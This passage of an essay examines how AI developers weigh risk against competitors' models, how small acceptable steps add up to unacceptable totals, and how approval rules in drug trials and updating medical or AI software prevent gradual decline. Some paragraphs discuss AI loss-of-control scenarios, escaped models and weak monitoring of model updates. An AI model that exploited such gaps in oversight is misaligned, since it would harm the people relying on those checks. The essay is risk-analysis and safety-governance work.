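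Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. If 30 have never heard of the unguarded rival model and another 20 cannot get it running, a well-guarded popular model still stops those 50. The other 50 might do more damage with both models than with one, because models have different strengths. Williams and colleagues consider it questionable that attackers will know about the rival model and switch to it, and unlikely that the models do not help each other. These judgements are based on reasoning, not measurements. The answer probably also depends on the attacker, since a government's hackers will know about the rival model and have the computers to run it, while a teenager may not.

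The argument for measuring risk against AI already in use mostly fails for accidents, such as harmful medical advice or a chatbot that worsens someone's mental illness, because accident risk grows with the number of users exposed. Suppose a model seriously harms 1 user in a million each year with good safeguards and 10 in a million with poor ones. A developer with 50 million users can expect 50 serious harms a year with good safeguards and 500 with poor ones. Good safeguards would therefore prevent 450 serious harms a year among its users, even if a rival's safeguards were poor.

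A developer might reply that strict safeguards would drive its users to the rival. In this example, if 5 million of the 50 million users left, the expected harms would be 45 among those who stayed and 50 among those who left, for a total of 95, still far below 500. This objection would hold only if the safeguards drove away nearly all users.

Risks from models acting on their own can also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, in which people could no longer stop or correct it. A second such model could double the chance, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous. But the second model adds less risk if both are likely to fail for the same reason, because in many cases where it fails, the first has already failed.

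Critics of marginal risk sometimes compare AI companies with careless virus laboratories. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic has an 11% chance over a year, and two such laboratories have a 21% chance between them. The second adds almost as much risk as the first, so it cannot excuse itself by pointing to the first. In this case, a correct calculation of marginal risk supports the critics. A company would be wrong to assume that it adds little risk because its rival already contributes a lot.

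### Smaller steps and more developers

A developer can avoid a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Under a limit of 10% per release, a single release that raises risk by 30% would fail, but three releases that each raise it by about 9.1% would all pass and could reach the same total by the same date. Under a limit of 1%, the developer would need 27 releases. In principle, any increase passes if the developer divides it into small enough steps.

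Testing and launching a model cost money, so a developer cannot split its releases indefinitely. Even a developer that takes small steps for the good reasons behind staged deployment may exceed any total risk that people would have accepted at the start. A limit on how much risk can increase per month would remove the advantage of splitting releases.

A monthly limit on the risk each developer can add still lets total risk rise faster as more developers join. If the limit is 1% of the total and ten developers each add that much, total risk grows by about 10% in a month. If it keeps compounding at that rate, it more than triples in a year.

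Adding up the developers' contributions in this way can overstate the risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once. For example, three reckless developers might each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, an equal chance of being first, and only a 10% chance of having made their AI safe by then. If the first powerful AI is safe, it prevents any unsafe ones that might follow, and if it is unsafe, everyone dies. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or about 89%.

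| Developers | Chance that someone builds the AI | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer raises the risk only from 86.4% to 89.28%. If its two rivals will continue regardless, stopping would reduce the chance of catastrophe by just 2.88 points. Dividing the total risk equally among the three would assign it about 30 points, far more than it can prevent alone.

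The calculation is correct about one developer's choice, but it does not make the group's conduct acceptable. All three developers can truthfully claim a marginal risk of 2.88 points, since each faces the same two rivals. These add up to 8.64 points, while the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. No developer's marginal risk includes the remaining 80 or so points, even though they would disappear if all three stopped together.

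Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could correctly argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable. Meta's 2025 safety framework could run into this difficulty because it places a model at the critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, perhaps neither would meet that description, although it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

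The example with three developers also takes the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Each extra developer could make an agreement to stop harder to reach and easier to break. But when the risk is as high as 72% for a single developer, no developer has a sensible reason to go ahead even alone, so they mainly need to be able to trust one another to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. If the risk were much lower and the profits high, each developer might prefer to continue even after the others had stopped, and an agreement would need enforcement.

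### If one careful developer stops alone

The strongest argument for considering competitors is Anthropic's argument that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is about total risk, although developers use it to defend decisions based on marginal risk. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic added that the careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research, so the world could be less safe than if it had carried on. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

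A small change to the example with three developers can test this argument. Suppose one more careful developer has a 25% chance of making its AI safe, while its two rivals still have a 10% chance each. The chance of catastrophe is 84.3% if all three continue and 86.4% if the careful developer withdraws. Anthropic's reasoning holds in this case, since the careful developer slightly lowers the risk by staying.

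Suppose that competition from the careful developer makes its rivals hurry, so their chance of making a safe AI falls from 10% to 5%. With all three in the race, the chance of catastrophe is 87.6%, and the careful developer would do better to withdraw. The argument therefore depends on how much safer the careful developer is and how its presence affects the others, and comparing its model with those already on the market doesn't establish either.

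The argument also justifies continued development better than it justifies weaker safeguards. A company can often keep competing without dropping its protections, provided they are affordable. Anthropic reported that it had introduced its current level of safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. It expects more trouble protecting against the most capable government hackers, since a report by the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible". The case for relying on what competitors do is strongest for measures like these, which could stop a company from competing at all.

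Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that AI companies face a collective-action problem, in which each has reason to do something that is bad for all of them together. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. Under the old policy, Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable, but it could relax its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that relying on this exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that it added little risk, even when it added a lot. They think it is better for the company to drop a promise openly than to leave in place one it would not honour.

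Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a related concession in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, but that readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The rewrite also changed the effect of doubt about competitors, which used to be a reason for Anthropic to keep stronger requirements and may now be a reason not to adopt them. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strong requirements for future models and could lower them if others did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker requirements and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply and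 will have to use its judgement.

If this is a collective action problem, the obvious solution is a rule that binds every developer. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers need to provide safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

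### A sudden race or a slow rise

Measuring a model's risk against competitors' models can lower standards quickly or slowly. In what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safeguard and others soon follow to avoid losing customers, so the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the competitor, but such a promise limits the damage only a little. If three companies have safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and one drops to 40, the other two could drop to 45 and still keep it.

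The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current standard, and share enough information for others to judge what that standard is. This would discourage a company from being the first to drop to 40. But the industry's standard is also a moving baseline, and if several companies weakened their safeguards, the commitment would require less of everyone.

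Competition can also raise standards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works and can adopt it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment and hope other companies will copy it. They also worry that some companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports it introduced.

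In the "boiling frog" dynamic, risk can rise slowly without any one company acting differently from the rest. Williams and colleagues expect a public backlash to be less immediate in this case, though researchers or journalists may still notice the trend, especially after an accident. A government could respond to a sudden race by stopping the company that started it. With a slow rise, there may be no such company, and the government would have no reason to act until it knew the total risk.

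## Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total

Risk can rise slowly to a level nobody would have chosen, even if every decision along the way was reasonable. The limit may be vague, so that no step clearly crosses it, or each step may add too little risk to detect. People may also measure each step correctly and accept it without adding up the total. These cases are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

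| Why the total escapes attention | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is vague | Nobody can say which minute makes a hospital wait too long | Choosing a limit |
| The steps are too small to detect | Two cups of coffee differ by a hundredth of a sugar cube | Comparing cups that are further apart |
| People accept steps that they can measure | A rent rises by 3% a year and doubles in 24 years | Adding up the steps |

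Only a vague limit produces a true sorites argument. The rent is simple arithmetic.

### A limit with no exact boundary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the sorites to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Here is the argument applied to waiting times in a hospital emergency department:

1. A wait of 1 minute is acceptable.
2. If a wait of *n* minutes is acceptable, a wait of *n* + 1 minutes is acceptable too.
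3. Therefore, a wait of 1,000 minutes is acceptable.

Both premises look true, and the conclusion follows from applying the second one 999 times, but nobody thinks patients should wait nearly 17 hours. The problem is that no minute is clearly the last acceptable one, even though a clock shows exactly how long each patient has waited. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions whose answers we lack the means to find from questions that are themselves incomplete, which research cannot settle.

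The argument can also be run in reverse. If a wait of 1,000 minutes is unacceptable, and taking one minute off an unacceptable wait never makes it acceptable, then even a one-minute wait is unacceptable. Supporters of a change can use the sorites to excuse the last step and opponents can use it to condemn the first, but neither use should persuade anyone.

Most attempts to solve the paradox reject the second premise, but for different reasons. Epistemicists believe that there is an exact last acceptable minute and that nobody can know which it is. On this view, one step makes an acceptable wait unacceptable, perhaps the step from 211 minutes to 212. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, adds that a person can know that a wait is acceptable only if slightly longer waits are acceptable too. Nobody can therefore recognise the boundary on reaching it, so anyone who has to stop somewhere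 should stop early, while the next few steps are still clearly acceptable.

Supervaluationists deny that the boundary is sharp. They think there are many reasonable ways to make "acceptable" precise, say with a limit anywhere from 60 to 300 minutes, and they count a statement as true only if it is true on all of them. Each limit has a last acceptable minute, so the second premise is false on all of them, even though that minute differs from one limit to another. On this view, a hospital's limit is a choice within a range. England's National Health Service chose four hours. Any limit would separate two waits that hardly differ, as this one separates 240 minutes from 241, but having no limit would allow a wait of 1,000 minutes.

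On either view, someone who takes the cases one at a time has to change her answer at some point, but she can't show that it is the right point. Philosophers call this version of the puzzle the forced march. A reviewer who refuses only steps that are clearly worse than the one before will never refuse, so she needs a reason to stop that does not depend on the difference between neighbouring steps.

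### Differences too small to notice

People's failure to notice small differences is a separate problem that would remain even if the limit were exact. Economists usually assume that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956) dropped that assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. He imagined a person offered 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent at all 400 steps, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

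Luce called this pattern a semiorder. If *b*(*x*) is how bad an option is, a person judges *x* worse than *y* only when *b*(*x*) − *b*(*y*) > *d*, where *d* is the threshold for noticing a difference. Suppose the cups are numbered from 0 to 400 and the drinker's threshold is a quarter of a cube. Cup 25 is not noticeably worse than cup 0, nor is cup 50 noticeably worse than cup 25, because each difference is exactly 0.25 cubes, which does not exceed the threshold. But cup 50 has half a cube more than cup 0, so it is noticeably worse. A series of steps can therefore add up to a noticeably worse result even if no single step is noticeably worse than the one before. The same is true of "not worse" in a drug trial that accepts any loss within a fixed margin.

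A drinker who keeps cup 0 on the table can tell apart cups that taste the same side by side. Cups 25 and 26 taste the same when she compares them directly, but only cup 26 tastes sweeter than cup 0.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) added a reward for every step. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings and then either stay put or move up one, permanently, for $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he would rather have the money. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in agony, and he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Each of his preferences looks sensible by itself, but together they are circular.

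Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he gets there, he will prefer to take one more step, and the standard theory of rational choice gives him no reason to refuse.

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) defend the standard theory by denying that every step is harmless. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He describes distant settings differently, so how often he uses a given description must change between some adjacent settings. In an example from *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman 2012), he calls the pain "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next, which is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average.

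He would have to rate each setting about 65,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. But he does not need to find the step to know that the steps harm him. If he would want $50 million to live at setting 1,000, he would want an average of $50,000 per step, so at some point $10,000 is too little.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the general problem. One of their examples is smoking. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer. One cigarette is then almost safe, but 20 a day for 40 years, or 292,000 cigarettes, brings the chance to about 95%. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure at the same risk, the standard theory applies equally to each choice, so it supports only smoking always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is plainly reasonable to smoke a few and quit. A defender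 of the standard theory could answer that a smoker who accepts each cigarette but not the total has misjudged whether one or the other is worth the risk.

Their own solution starts from projects with no exact point of completion, such as writing a book. An author who reads one more newspaper article will still finish her book, but if she always chooses another article, she won't. The project requires her to work often enough but not at any particular moment, and it permits her to work even when she would rather read. In the same way, the self-torturer wants a life mostly free of pain as well as enough money. He may stop at any of many settings, even though one more step would earn him more money, and he must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable. On this account, a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is.

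In another of their cases, Barry has chronic back pain that hurts as much as one of the device's settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He should accept, because there will be no more injections. An increase that is acceptable on its own may be unacceptable as one of a series, so anyone who reviews steps one at a time has to ask whether more are likely.

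Critics think the standard theory is adequate. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, argues that people's interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, so there is no blurred line between success and failure. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects cannot justify a new theory of rational choice if they merely produce sorites arguments, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not shown that the self-torturer's case is anything more. The two sides disagree about why the self-torturer should stop, but they agree that he should, and that he will go wrong if he counts every unnoticeable difference as zero.

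Philosophers also disagree about how strictly someone should follow a plan to stop. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, provided 26 is also acceptable. That seems right for a person who can trust herself to stop soon. A committee has more reason to keep to its planned limit, because its members change and new ones may not know how many exceptions their predecessors made.

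### Small contributions from many people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim, who ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Each can say that he made no difference, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with this defence.

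Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers that some of the torturers do make a difference. He begins with cases in which one act can trigger a large effect. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of adding a crate. The expected effect is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that a supply chain with a lot of slack can absorb most small changes in demand, so the expected effect of one purchase may be far below the average effect.

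Kagan then argues that the torture must work in a similar way. With every switch off, a victim says he is not in pain, and with all thousand on, he says he is. His answer must change somewhere, perhaps only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, so at least one switch must change how he feels. As with the coffee drinker's cups, states 66 and 67 might feel the same when he compares them directly, but 67 might still feel different from state 0 when 66 does not.

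Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no precise point at which the harm begins. If a village overfishes its lake, for instance, there might be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. The boundary might instead be sharp but depend on the weather and luck, so that catching one more fish could push the population past it, even though nobody could know in advance which fish that would be.

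Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that Nefsky exposed serious weaknesses in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion is false. According to Gunnemyr, the best theories of vagueness imply that there is a threshold in every such case, but the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter, crossing it may do no harm that counts. Gunnemyr also doubts that comparing two states with a third will always distinguish them. A comparison with state 0 can still show that the total has become serious, even when it cannot show which switch made it so.

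In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky rejects the assumption that a person helps bring about an outcome only by making a difference to it. If she is right, a torturer can have a reason to refuse even if refusing would not change how much anyone suffers.

In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006), Chrisoula Andreou argues that even people with no conflicts among them could ruin their environment. Because the damage from each convenience is negligible, they could keep choosing one more until they reached a state they all considered disastrous. An agreement among rivals would remove the incentive to cheat, but they would still have to agree on where to stop.

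### Steps that people measure and accept

When people know the size of every increase, as in the example of ten releases that each raise risk by 10%, they can calculate the total. It is puzzling that institutions so often don't do this calculation, or do it and proceed anyway.

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, blamed such outcomes on the way markets divide a large choice into small ones. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), he described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The railway was the only reliable way to travel in all weather, but people often preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Each traveller decided how to make one journey, and nobody asked them whether the town should keep its railway. Suppose the trains lost $150,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to keep them available in bad weather. The service would have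 been worth $200,000 a year to them on top of the fares, but the railway earned nothing from people who only wanted the option.

Kahn's travellers could make the right choice for every journey and still lose a railway service they wanted to keep. Their case suggests that exact information about each step is not enough, and that someone also has to put the larger question to the people it affects. But an example from one town cannot show how often this happens.

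Voters and officials may see the larger question and still let small changes through. The law professor Eugene Volokh calls this a small-change-tolerance slippery slope in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). People have little time to study minor proposals, and anyone who fights one may look petty or extreme. Once a proposal becomes law, it is part of the status quo, and the next one looks minor too. Judges can similarly extend a precedent slightly to cover a new case, and later judges can extend the new precedent.

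Repeated compromises can also add up to an unacceptable total if only one side keeps asking for more. Suppose the current limit on some activity is 0, one side wants 100, and every dispute ends halfway between the current limit and 100. The limit rises to 50, then 75, then 87.5, even though each settlement looks balanced.

Volokh does not think such slopes are inevitable. Whether a first step leads to a second depends on how voters, legislators and judges behave, so an opponent of the first step needs evidence that they will tolerate the later ones.

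### Where a step-by-step argument fails

Small steps do not always add up to a large total, because later steps may reverse earlier ones. If a risk rises by 10 points a year for five years and then falls by 10 points a year for five more, it ends where it began. Steps can also shrink. Increases of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the last, never total more than 20. Anyone who predicts an unacceptable total needs evidence about the size and direction of the later steps.

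Taking one step does not necessarily make the next more likely. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that a self-torturer who passes his planned stopping point can expect to continue to the last setting, 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person knows the last setting is unacceptable and so has good reason to expect to stop before it. For a real person or institution, past behaviour is a better guide than either argument. If it has already passed several of its own stopping points, others have little reason to trust that it will stop at the next.

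When the total has a known limit, one more step can matter even if it is no larger than the steps before it. Suppose a lift has a limit of 1,000 kilograms and each passenger weighs 75. Thirteen passengers weigh 975 kilograms and fourteen weigh 1,050, so the fourteenth has to wait, even though he is no heavier than the first. The engineers could perhaps have chosen 1,010 instead, and the cable would not snap at 1,001, but the limit still works if the scale weighs everyone in the lift together. A scale that weighed only the latest passenger would read 75 kilograms each time and never show that the lift was over its limit.

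## Statistical models of repeated approval

Regulators sometimes approve a treatment that may be slightly worse than the existing one. If each approved treatment becomes the comparator for the next, quality can decline gradually. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep and have worried about it for more than twenty years. Their models quantify quality, so anyone can check which approval rules prevent a decline.

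### A loss that every trial allows

When doctors already have a treatment that prevents deaths, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo. Researchers can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) explains that a small loss can be reasonable if the new drug is safer or easier to take.

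Suppose the existing treatment cures 90% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in cure rates, and the new treatment passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points. If every new treatment is 5 points worse than the last and still passes, the cure rate falls to 85%, 80%, 75% and then 70%. After four approvals, the cure rate has fallen by 20 points, although the margin in each trial was only 5.

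This is the worst case and very unlikely, since a treatment that is exactly 5 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing. A treatment with a smaller loss is much more likely to pass. With 1,000 patients in each group, one that cures 88% instead of 90% passes about 57% of the time.

Chance also makes the recorded loss smaller than the true loss. A treatment that is 2 points worse passes only if its trial result is not too bad, so the treatments that pass have had luckier results than average. In this example, they look only about 1 point worse. If four treatments in a row pass such trials, each truly 2 points worse than the last, the recorded losses add up to about 3 points on average, while the true loss is 8. A new trial of the fourth treatment against the original would avoid this bias.

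### When chains of drug trials go wrong

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials to estimate how often bio-creep would occur. Each series began with a placebo-controlled trial of a first drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. Patients on the placebo suffered the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. To be approved, a new drug had to keep at least half the effect, on a logarithmic scale, of the drug it was tested against. The researchers called a drug ineffective if its ratio was 1.1 or less. Three successive approvals that each kept exactly half the effect would reduce the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.05.

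Such a collapse was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. An ineffective drug won approval in at most 6% of the 1,000 runs for each setting, and in fewer than 1% for most settings. It probably helped that the comparator was usually the approved drug that looked best. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe most fully, the standard drug sometimes got better and sometimes got worse, and its median ratio was still 1.5 at the end.

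Bio-creep became more common when the drugs' effects faded. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Ineffective drugs then passed in up to 16.3% of runs and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. With five times as many recorded outcomes per trial, ineffective drugs still passed in up to 10.2% of runs. When the analysis ignored uncertainty about how well the comparator worked, the figures rose to 48% for ineffective drugs and 36% for harmful ones.

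The chains that failed also tended to start with a drug whose estimated effect was high by chance. In one setting with fading effects, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.9 in runs that later let through an ineffective drug and about 1.7 in the others, although the true ratio was no higher than 1.5. An exaggerated estimate makes later trials easier to pass because the allowance is half the estimated effect.

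The source of the new drugs also matters. In one comparison, again with fading effects, ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of runs when the new drugs' average quality was always slightly below that of the current standard, and in none when the average stayed fixed. AI developers often build a new version from the previous one, so a flaw in one version can carry over to the next, much as it did in these simulations.

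Real trials often use generous margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) collected 174 trials and found a median margin of 10 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes such as a cure. It then simulated how well the margins screened out worse treatments. If 69% of new treatments are worse than their comparators, an average of 52% of those that pass are still worse. If half are worse, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. Nobody knows the true share of new treatments that are worse, and many of these losses would be small, but a single trial with a typical margin screens out worse treatments only weakly.

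Mistakes in running a trial can further increase the chance of passing a treatment that should fail. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that when patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike. If 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly passing the treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

One remedy is to keep the original placebo trials in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the comparator's own placebo trials, not only on its result against an earlier drug. This ties the chain of comparisons to a fixed reference but doesn't solve the problem of fading effects. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, says that estimates of the standard treatment's benefit need to be precise and relevant to the new trial. A ten-year-old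 placebo trial may give a precise estimate that is no longer relevant.

### Approval rules for software that keeps changing

Manufacturers can update software far more often than they can replace a drug. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only medical algorithms that did not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update approved algorithms under a plan agreed in advance, which led to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The 2019 proposal did not specify a rule for deciding which updates should pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon compared six possible rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), later published in *Biometrics*.

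In this model, a manufacturer makes software that classifies people as ill or healthy. At each time step, the manufacturer proposes a new version after seeing all earlier results, then tests it on data from new patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the software correctly identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improves.

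These conditions still allow a steady decline. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Both measures are now 78.75%, so two acceptable updates have made the software worse, and the manufacturer can repeat the process.

The simplest rules are to deploy every update or none. A manufacturer could also test each new version against the last approved version, or against the original. Feng and colleagues designed two stricter rules that require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest approved version to the newest and stop at the first failure, so adding comparisons does not raise the chance of a wrong approval.

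Under both strict rules, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. Feng and colleagues define the bad approval count as the expected number of such approvals in a recent period. In the simulations, the count rule kept it to 0.2 in a period of 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of the allowed count, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the period. If the period never ended, the allowed count would run out and good updates would have little chance of passing.

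The ratio rule instead limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a manufacturer whose software keeps improving can test updates more freely. If the rule counted approvals rather than improvements, a manufacturer could abuse it by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other, and collecting an approval each time.

In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposed the alternating losses described above for 200 time steps. In another, its proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved in ten-step stretches. The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

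| Rule for new versions | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy none | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Deploy all | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version (count rule) | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with every approved version (ratio rule) | 77.7% | 79.9% |

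When the manufacturer compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell by about 7 points over roughly nine updates. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this decline. In the other simulation, however, once the software had improved, this rule allowed later versions to lose most of the gain and still pass, and the manufacturer deployed about 42 updates on average, many of them bad.

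A fixed baseline limits how far quality can fall below its starting level, but it does not protect later gains. If an AI developer made its third release much safer than the first, the sixth release could lose that improvement and still pass a check against the first.

The two strict rules prevented deterioration in both simulations but delayed good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was about 75% or 76% under the strict rules, 77% when the manufacturer compared each one with the last approved version, and 79% when it deployed them all. Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic rule of this kind could control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggested a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

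### Updates proposed by AI

AI systems can now propose changes to other AI systems, or to themselves, so a series of updates can be very long. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied AI systems that carry out statistical tests. One tested whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product, and another tested whether a new feature in a shopping app increases purchases. A language model proposed ten successive updates, meant to detect more real effects while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

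One approach was to deploy every update that detected more real effects than the current version. Its false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit in all 20 runs of the drug example and in 19 of 20 runs of the shopping example, where it reached 81.7%. An analyst that reports effects more often will detect more real ones, but it will also report more false ones.

The paper's method, continual validation, tests each proposed version on newly simulated data in which the correct answer is always no. The version passes only if its false-positive rate is convincingly below a fixed limit of 4.52% in every scenario. Each version also runs alongside the same reference analysis, so small differences between successive versions cannot build up unnoticed.

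Even a fixed limit can fail if the developer proposes enough updates. If each bad version has a 5% chance of being approved, the chance that at least one of 20 is approved is 64%. Sun and colleagues therefore make the test stricter with each attempt, allowing a chance of error on attempt *r* proportional to 1/*r*². The first attempt gets about 61% of the total allowance for updates and the tenth gets 0.6%. This keeps the chance of ever deploying a bad version at or below 0.5%, however many updates the developer proposes. No run exceeded the limit, and the final versions had 82% and 96% of an ideal rule's detection power.

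A moving baseline can also be safe if it has no margin. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that compares each candidate with the current system and promotes it only on strong evidence that it is better. If every step is a real improvement, the system cannot get worse overall. The method corrects for picking the luckiest of several candidates, for testing over many rounds, and for candidates that adapt to earlier results on the same test. In experiments with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round, as many as 20.7% of promotions under other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE.

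REUSE also keeps a running minimum for the total improvement since the starting system, the kind of figure missing from the example of ten AI releases. But REUSE's guarantee covers only the score it tests. In the shopping example, detection improved while the false-positive rate rose sharply, so a developer would also need to set limits on other important outcomes.

Some medical software now uses fixed and moving baselines together. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. A later one scored 70.2%, which was above the absolute minimum of 66% but more than the permitted 1.5 points below the original, so the system sent it for human review. But the system approved the next version, even though it scored lower still, at 69.7%, and raised a separate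 alarm about the version already in use.

AEGIS also handled software that outlines brain tumours on scans. After a release that scored 74.2, the next five candidates scored between 69.8 and 72.3. All five exceeded the fixed minimum of 67.6, but AEGIS rejected them because they were worse than the last release. These were demonstrations on existing data, and the researchers deliberately distorted some of the sepsis data.

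The approach has also been used for a real product, Fibresolve, an AI tool for diagnosing a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, an update to the tool had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity, and had to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

### Alarms that get used to a rise

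Monitoring can have the same weakness as testing. *RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems, proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently, for instance when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. Ten updates that each change 2% of these outcomes would produce ten readings of 2%, whether the changes cancel out or add up to 20%. *RADE* also recommends keeping a permanent set of test requests, which would let a developer compare the newest version with the first.

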